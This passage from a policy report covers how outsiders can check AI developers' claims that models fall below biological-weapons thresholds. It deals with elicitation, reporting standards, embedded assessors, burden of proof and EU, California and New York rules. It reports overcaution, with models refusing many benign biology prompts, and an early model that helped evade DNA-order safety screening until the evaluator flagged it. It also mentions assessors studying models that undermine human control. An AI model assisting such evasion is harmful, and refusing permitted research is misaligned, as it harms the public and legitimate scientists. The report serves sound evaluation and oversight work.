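In May, all of Gemini's refusals were in the model's own replies, but by July nearly all of them came from a separate filter that blocked the request. Someone who gave Gemini a virology test in both months could have seen its score fall sharply, even if the underlying model's knowledge of virology had not changed.

SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly and publishes the results. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of benign prompts Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7% within a week, while the model still refused almost all the hazardous ones. Outsiders can use this record to see whether a model's safeguards were changing around the time of a test.

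Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A downloaded copy stays the same, and a tester with enough skill and computing power can train it to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Of the open-weight models in the BioTIER study, gpt-oss-120b refused the largest share of hazardous prompts, 47.1%, so training it to stop refusing could considerably change its score on other tests.

A model's score also depends on the tools the tester gives it. When the US AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, access to bioinformatics software raised the model's score on biology questions, especially those about DNA and protein sequences. The version the institute received also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, so the testers had to adapt their software. An outsider who didn't make those changes would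 have underestimated the model.

If an outsider builds better tools and gets a higher score with them than the developer did, the outsider has to describe the tools. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the difference came from better elicitation or from a mistake.

### Comparing the scores

A model's score can be compared with experts' scores only if both answered the same questions in the same format. SecureBio now has a second version of its virology test, VCT-v2, that is harder to pass by using shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so clues in the original questions probably don't explain much of its lead over virologists. But the virologists' average of about 22% comes from the original version, so anyone who cites a VCT-v2 score needs a baseline for that version. Open Philanthropy has also funded SecureBio to compare models with groups of experts on VCT,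 and the groups should score higher than virologists working alone.

Small differences between an outsider's score and a developer's usually mean little. If the 322 VCT questions are a random sample of the questions SecureBio could have asked, a score of 57% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. On a set of 33 questions, the margin is about 17 points. SecureBio's and OpenAI's VCT scores for GPT-6 Astra were two points apart, which suggests that different teams can get similar results when both have suitable access to the model.

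If an outsider measures a much higher score for the model than the developer did, the difference needs explaining. If the scores agree, the outsider has confirmed the developer's measurement, and any remaining dispute is about what the score means.

### What the developer's report should say

Outsiders can compare their results with a developer's only if the developer explains how it got its own. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for question sets and similar automated tests in chemistry and biology. They first consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard does not yet fully cover human trials or red-teaming.

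One requirement is that the developer state, for each test, whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges that would count as evidence either way, justify them, and say whether it chose them before running the test.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer says in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and would call for further testing. Luca Righetti, who co-wrote the standard, had applied the same one-way logic to o1-preview.

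The developer also has to give *falsification conditions* for the report's overall conclusion, meaning the evidence that would have led it to conclude otherwise, and say whether it registered them in advance. A score range for one test is not enough, because a developer might accept that a model passed that test and still reasonably decide, from all the evidence, that the model was below the threshold.

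Outside tests would be much more powerful if the developer stated in advance what results would falsify its claim. Suppose a developer had written that it would treat its model as above the threshold if the model beat experts on both VCT and the written version of ProtocolQA. If an outsider then obtained both results, the developer would have to change its conclusion or explain why the condition had been wrong. Without such a statement, the developer can respond to any result by saying that it had also considered other evidence.

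Under the standard, developers should also report which safeguards were on during testing, so that readers can tell whether an outside score is comparable. Developers can leave sensitive details out of a public report if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body.

However, the standard covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

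### How three reports measured up

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were each met in full or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included providing example questions, full details of elicitation and falsification conditions.

The best result for any test in the Opus 4 report was 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly met, and in the Gemini report it was five of 19. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 for its written version of ProtocolQA, but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks.

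Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, which would reveal little to attackers or to future models in training. Missing elicitation details are a bigger problem than missing examples for someone trying to repeat a test, because any difference in scores could come from the prompts, the tools or the number of attempts.

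All three scorers had helped write the standard, and they accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their judgments. The companies had published their reports before the standard existed, so they could not have aimed to meet it. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, and the pass marks OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra are one example of this.

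### Testers with more access

Some outside organisations can test more than the released model. SecureBio had access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with full safeguards, one with the biological filters off, and one with no biological safeguards. It received the model on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

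SecureBio used this access to find a problem that the public could not have found. In one test, it asked the model to help evade the safety checks that companies run on DNA orders. With the external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous models tested the same way had refused all of them. In the versions meant for release, the filters blocked every request, which hid the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

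Outsiders given early access may test a version that the developer then changes before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. Outside teams have also gone beyond fixed question sets. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged an assessment of whether the model could produce feasible plans for laboratory work, which is closer to the threshold than choosing the right answer from a list.

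Government institutes have also tested models before release. The American institute, with help from specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, found that o1 was generally comparable to the best earlier models on multiple-choice biology questions. The British institute also tested o1's biological abilities but did not publish its findings. NIST called the published findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. Government testers can use questions that are too hazardous to publish, but the public then largely has to trust their conclusions.

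### Do the embedded assessors cover biology?

Since October 2026, some assessors have worked inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biology, and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

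METR's first published assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It also shows how much a company can still keep from readers. According to the assessment, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe which evidence they affected.

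In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. None of their announced projects is about biological or chemical weapons:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control or their own alignment, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
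- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and intends to test the systems that monitor models.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and correct their training.

The last two descriptions come from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

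GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. One reason to leave biology out at first is that an assessor needs to see a company's internal systems to judge those other risks, whereas SecureBio can learn a great deal about a model's biology capabilities from a version without safeguards.

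But an embedded biology assessor could learn some things that SecureBio's tests cannot show. The assessor could read the prompts and answers from private red-teaming, see how the company weighed one test against another, and check whether it changed its pass marks after seeing the results. They could also say publicly whether OpenAI had followed the internal thresholds that it did not share with METR for gpt-oss, even if the thresholds stayed confidential.

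### What a credible challenge must report

A member of the public can't get this access, but can make a result much harder to dismiss by reporting:

- **The claim:** the developer's exact wording, the threshold and the model it covers.
- **The questions:** which set and version, how many questions, the answer format, and whether the model could have seen them in training.
- **The model:** the exact version, the dates of the test, the settings, prompts and tools, and the number of attempts at each question.
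- **Refusals:** the share of questions refused, and the score with refusals counted as wrong, left out and counted as right.
- **The human comparison:** who the experts were, how many took part, what help they had, and whether they answered the same questions in the same format.
- **The uncertainty:** a margin of error for the score and for the gap between the model and the experts.
- **The link to the claim:** which part of the developer's argument the result affects, and what result would have led the critic to drop the challenge.

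## Who has to prove what when the evidence is inconclusive?

An outsider can report all of this and still not know whether the model has crossed the threshold. The right response then depends on which side has the *burden of proof*. The side with this burden loses the argument if the evidence is inconclusive.

We can use the invented numbers from earlier sections to see when the burden of proof matters. Suppose a developer with the burden must show that the chance its model has crossed the threshold is below 5%, while a critic with the burden must show that it is above 50%. In every row, outsiders have published a high score for the model.

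| Other evidence | Chance that the model has crossed | If the developer must show it is below | If the critic must show it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer had relied on a low score | 28% | Claim fails | Claim stands |
| The developer ran a trial and found no benefit to novices | 4% | Claim stands | Claim stands |
| Outsiders ran a large trial and found a clear benefit to novices | 88% | Claim fails | Claim fails |

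The rules disagree only in the first row, where the critic has undercut the claim without rebutting it. Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, which falls in the same range. On that estimate, OpenAI's claim would fail if OpenAI had to prove it but stand if critics had to disprove it.

The 5% and 50% limits are arbitrary, but there is a way to choose better ones. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including delays and blocked research. Adding them is worthwhile on average if

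*p* × *H* > *C*.

When *p* is 28%, this holds if *H* is more than about 3.6 times *C*. A 5% limit suits someone who thinks the harm is 20 times the cost, and a 50% limit suits someone who thinks it is only twice as large. Two people can therefore agree on what a virology score shows and still disagree on whether the developer should act on it.

### The case for making the developer prove it

Wrongly clearing a dangerous model could be much worse than wrongly restricting a safe one, because a company can later remove an unnecessary filter but nobody can undo an epidemic. In the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for cases where there isn't yet enough scientific data to assess a risk fully.

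The developer also controls most of the evidence. It has the version of the model without safeguards, the transcripts of private red-teaming and the reasons for its pass marks. METR asked OpenAI twice for clear criteria for a High rating and did not get them, even though it was working under a confidentiality agreement. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could protect its claim by running fewer tests and publishing less.

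But if Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests set no upper bound on a model's abilities, no developer can prove with certainty that an ability is missing, so this rule would be impossible to satisfy if taken strictly. The standard therefore has to be lower than certainty, and even a moderate one can be hard to meet when a claim depends on several uncertain conditions at once.

### The case for making the critic prove it

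Safeguards hinder people who have done nothing wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly a quarter of the benign prompts in the BioTIER study. Samwald and colleagues want developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which they acknowledge takes more technical effort than a blunter method. If a developer must keep restrictions until someone proves them unnecessary, biologists could lose useful help for years because nobody has run the right trial.

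A second objection is that nearly every new model passes some of the tests. Zephyr-7B, a small model that almost nobody considered dangerous, beat the experts on WMDP's biology questions. If any high score could rebut a below-threshold claim, developers would have to treat harmless models as dangerous, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between models.

This is a good argument against treating a high score as proof of danger, but a weaker one against putting the burden of proof on the developer. A high WMDP score rebuts only a claim that depends on the model doing badly on WMDP or a similar test, so a developer with a good trial can accept the score and keep its claim.

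The more basic objection is that the evidence for any such danger is poor. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published research and concluded that it did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Its conclusion begins with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

One early study gave chatbots to three groups of three or four students with no scientific training. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift.

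Three later studies, by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, did make that comparison. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report the statistics or the methods. Peppin and colleagues call all three results non-significant in a table caption, which slightly overstates what the table shows. They also note that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies.

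Their other main argument is that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs. An attacker must also obtain materials, make the agent and release it, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had connected access to a chatbot with success at those later stages. They recommend studying the whole process, with proper control groups, and warn against requiring developers to run assessments that lack scientific validity.

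The review covers models only up to 2024. Zhang and colleagues have since found large gains for novices on computer-based tasks, so the worry is harder to call speculative. But Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear gain in completed work, which supports the review's warning about the limits of information alone.

Even in 2024, small studies that found no significant uplift were weak evidence that there was none. Peppin and colleagues call the risk a future one rather than an immediate one, but say that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Their standard also applies to low scores, so if question sets are too far removed from a real attack for a high score to prove danger, a developer needs a careful argument before using a low score to prove safety.

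### What developers' own frameworks do

The leading developers now mostly act as if the burden of proof were theirs when the danger is help with known weapons. They add safeguards when they cannot rule out that danger, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

Developers do not always apply the same rule to higher thresholds. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be below the novel-weapons threshold, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It seems to have decided which conclusion was more likely rather than required proof that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI was stricter in cybersecurity, where it tightened its controls once it could no longer rule out that a model had reached its Critical threshold.

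In every case the company also decides whether it has met its own burden of proof. A critic who undercuts the claim can ask for a new justification but cannot require one, though laws and codes could change that.

### The European code

The European Code comes closest to making the developer prove its case. A company that signs it agrees to develop or release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The company must give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models, a detailed justification for that conclusion, including a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation.

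Under the Code, a developer must show that the risk from its model is acceptable. If its claim to be below a threshold fails, it can still release the model if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. But the Code also requires signatories to define risk levels by what a model can do, including at least one level higher than any the model has reached. So a company that uses these levels always has to defend a claim that its model is below some threshold.

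Several other requirements would help someone who wanted to challenge such a claim:

- The developer must report how its test scores compare with human baselines, where these apply, and supply at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
- It must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which is close to the falsification conditions that McCaslin and colleagues proposed.
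- It must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined", for example because of new doubts about whether a test reflects the real world.
- It must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

Under the third requirement, evidence that undercuts a developer's justification can be enough to oblige the developer to revisit it, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. A high VCT score would probably do this if the developer's case depended on the model being poor at troubleshooting. However, the full report goes to the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so an outsider may not know which test the case depends on.

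Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. None of the chapter's ten commitments specifically bans misleading public statements about risk. Any penalties come from the Act rather than the Code.

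### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish and follow a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The state does not set the thresholds or require a developer to prove that a model is below one.

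The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The ban does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

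A high score alone would rarely be enough for such a case, because it does not show that a below-threshold claim is false, though it might help show that the claim was misleading. Anthropic said of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer rule the capability out. If a developer said this about a test and then cited the same test as proof that a stronger model was safe, the earlier statement would make the safety claim harder to defend as reasonable.

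The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also closer to what VCT measures than OpenAI's High threshold is, because it covers a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon and doesn't mention novices. But a test score does not establish the rest of the definition, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

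The definition also excludes information that is publicly available from other sources in substantially similar form. VCT leaves out questions that a web search can answer, so a developer would find it harder to use this exclusion to dismiss a VCT score than a WMDP score.

SB 53 does not specify who has to prove that a statement was made in good faith. In whistleblower cases, once an employee shows that reporting a danger probably contributed to a punishment, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The law has no similar rule for claims about what a model can do.

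New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban on misleading statements and the same good-faith exception as California's law, but it also requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail". The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

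| | What the developer must do | Misleading statements about risk | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Justify why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | No specific ban in the Code | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow its own framework; summarise its assessments | Banned, unless in good faith and reasonable | Attorney General |
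| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, with a detailed framework | Banned, with the same exception | Attorney General |

Both state laws also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes the framework more than a voluntary promise, but also gives developers a reason to word it vaguely. It would be much easier to show that a developer had broken a promise to treat any model scoring above 31% on VCT as dangerous than a promise to make a holistic judgment.

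### Has anyone formally disputed a threshold judgment?

No regulator or court seems to have publicly reviewed a developer's claim that its model was below a biological or chemical threshold. The closest disputes concern cybersecurity.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), both sides accepted that OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk in cybersecurity, but they disagreed about which safeguards its framework then required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's report. A dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold would probably be even harder to settle than this one, which was about what the developer must do once a model has crossed it.

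California's Attorney General has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. The office subpoenaed OpenAI in September after opening an investigation into an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case may show how a court treats a developer's statements about safety, but it concerns cybersecurity incidents rather than a disputed virology score.

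### Regular trials, with safeguards ready first

In the account of the Active Site trial published by METR, Luca Righetti suggests running large laboratory trials about twice a year, which would reduce how often anyone has to rely on a burden of proof. Developers would keep using question sets for each new model, and the trials would check whether people could still learn anything useful about real laboratory work from those question sets.

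The timing is meant to fit commercial release schedules. Developers often release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, while a rigorous trial takes many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. Righetti argues that requiring a trial before every release would be impractical and that testing several models together is more efficient.

Righetti argues that cost is less of an obstacle than people assume. The Active Site trial cost several times as much as the Virology Capabilities Test but less than LAB-Bench:

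| Study or question set | Cost, according to Righetti |
|---|---|
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million |
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million (estimate) |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million |

A question set loses much of its value once models can beat the experts, and Righetti points out that models have beaten most sets within months. This makes it less of an advantage that testers can reuse a set on new models. Staffing is the bigger obstacle to running trials, since the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. AI companies could pool money for such trials, or government institutes could run them.

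Checking question sets with trials may take more participants than this suggests. Active Site gave one group several companies' models at once, so its result can't show whether the model with the highest VCT score helped people most. Righetti says that giving participants another model is straightforward, but comparing models separately would require a group for each, or many trials over several years.

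The proposal allows developers to release a model before its trial, on the assumption that they can strengthen its safeguards if the trial finds a danger. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely, but makes exceptions where nobody can reverse the release, the stakes are too high to wait, or the next trial is too far away. OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies of gpt-oss if a later trial had found that the model helped novices, so the case for demanding strong evidence before release is much better for open-weight models.

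The arrangement works only if developers build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Righetti expects that recent filters took teams of engineers months to develop, and a company that started only after a bad result would have nothing ready. Using filters early also gives the company time to reduce wrongful refusals of scientific questions. With fewer wrongful refusals, adding safeguards becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of danger.

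Regular trials would still produce inconclusive results. Suppose everyone had agreed that it would be meaningful uplift to double a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. Active Site's 95% interval for that effect ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the success rate without models. A critic who had to prove a doubling would have failed, and so would a developer that had to rule one out.

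A second trial might not settle the question either. Active Site's trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing all three core tasks. Pooling it with another trial of the same size and equally useful models would raise that chance to a little over half. Righetti therefore advises companies to consider in advance which results would require them to put safeguards in place. Companies would need to consider inconclusive results like Active Site's, where the need for safeguards depends on who has to prove what.
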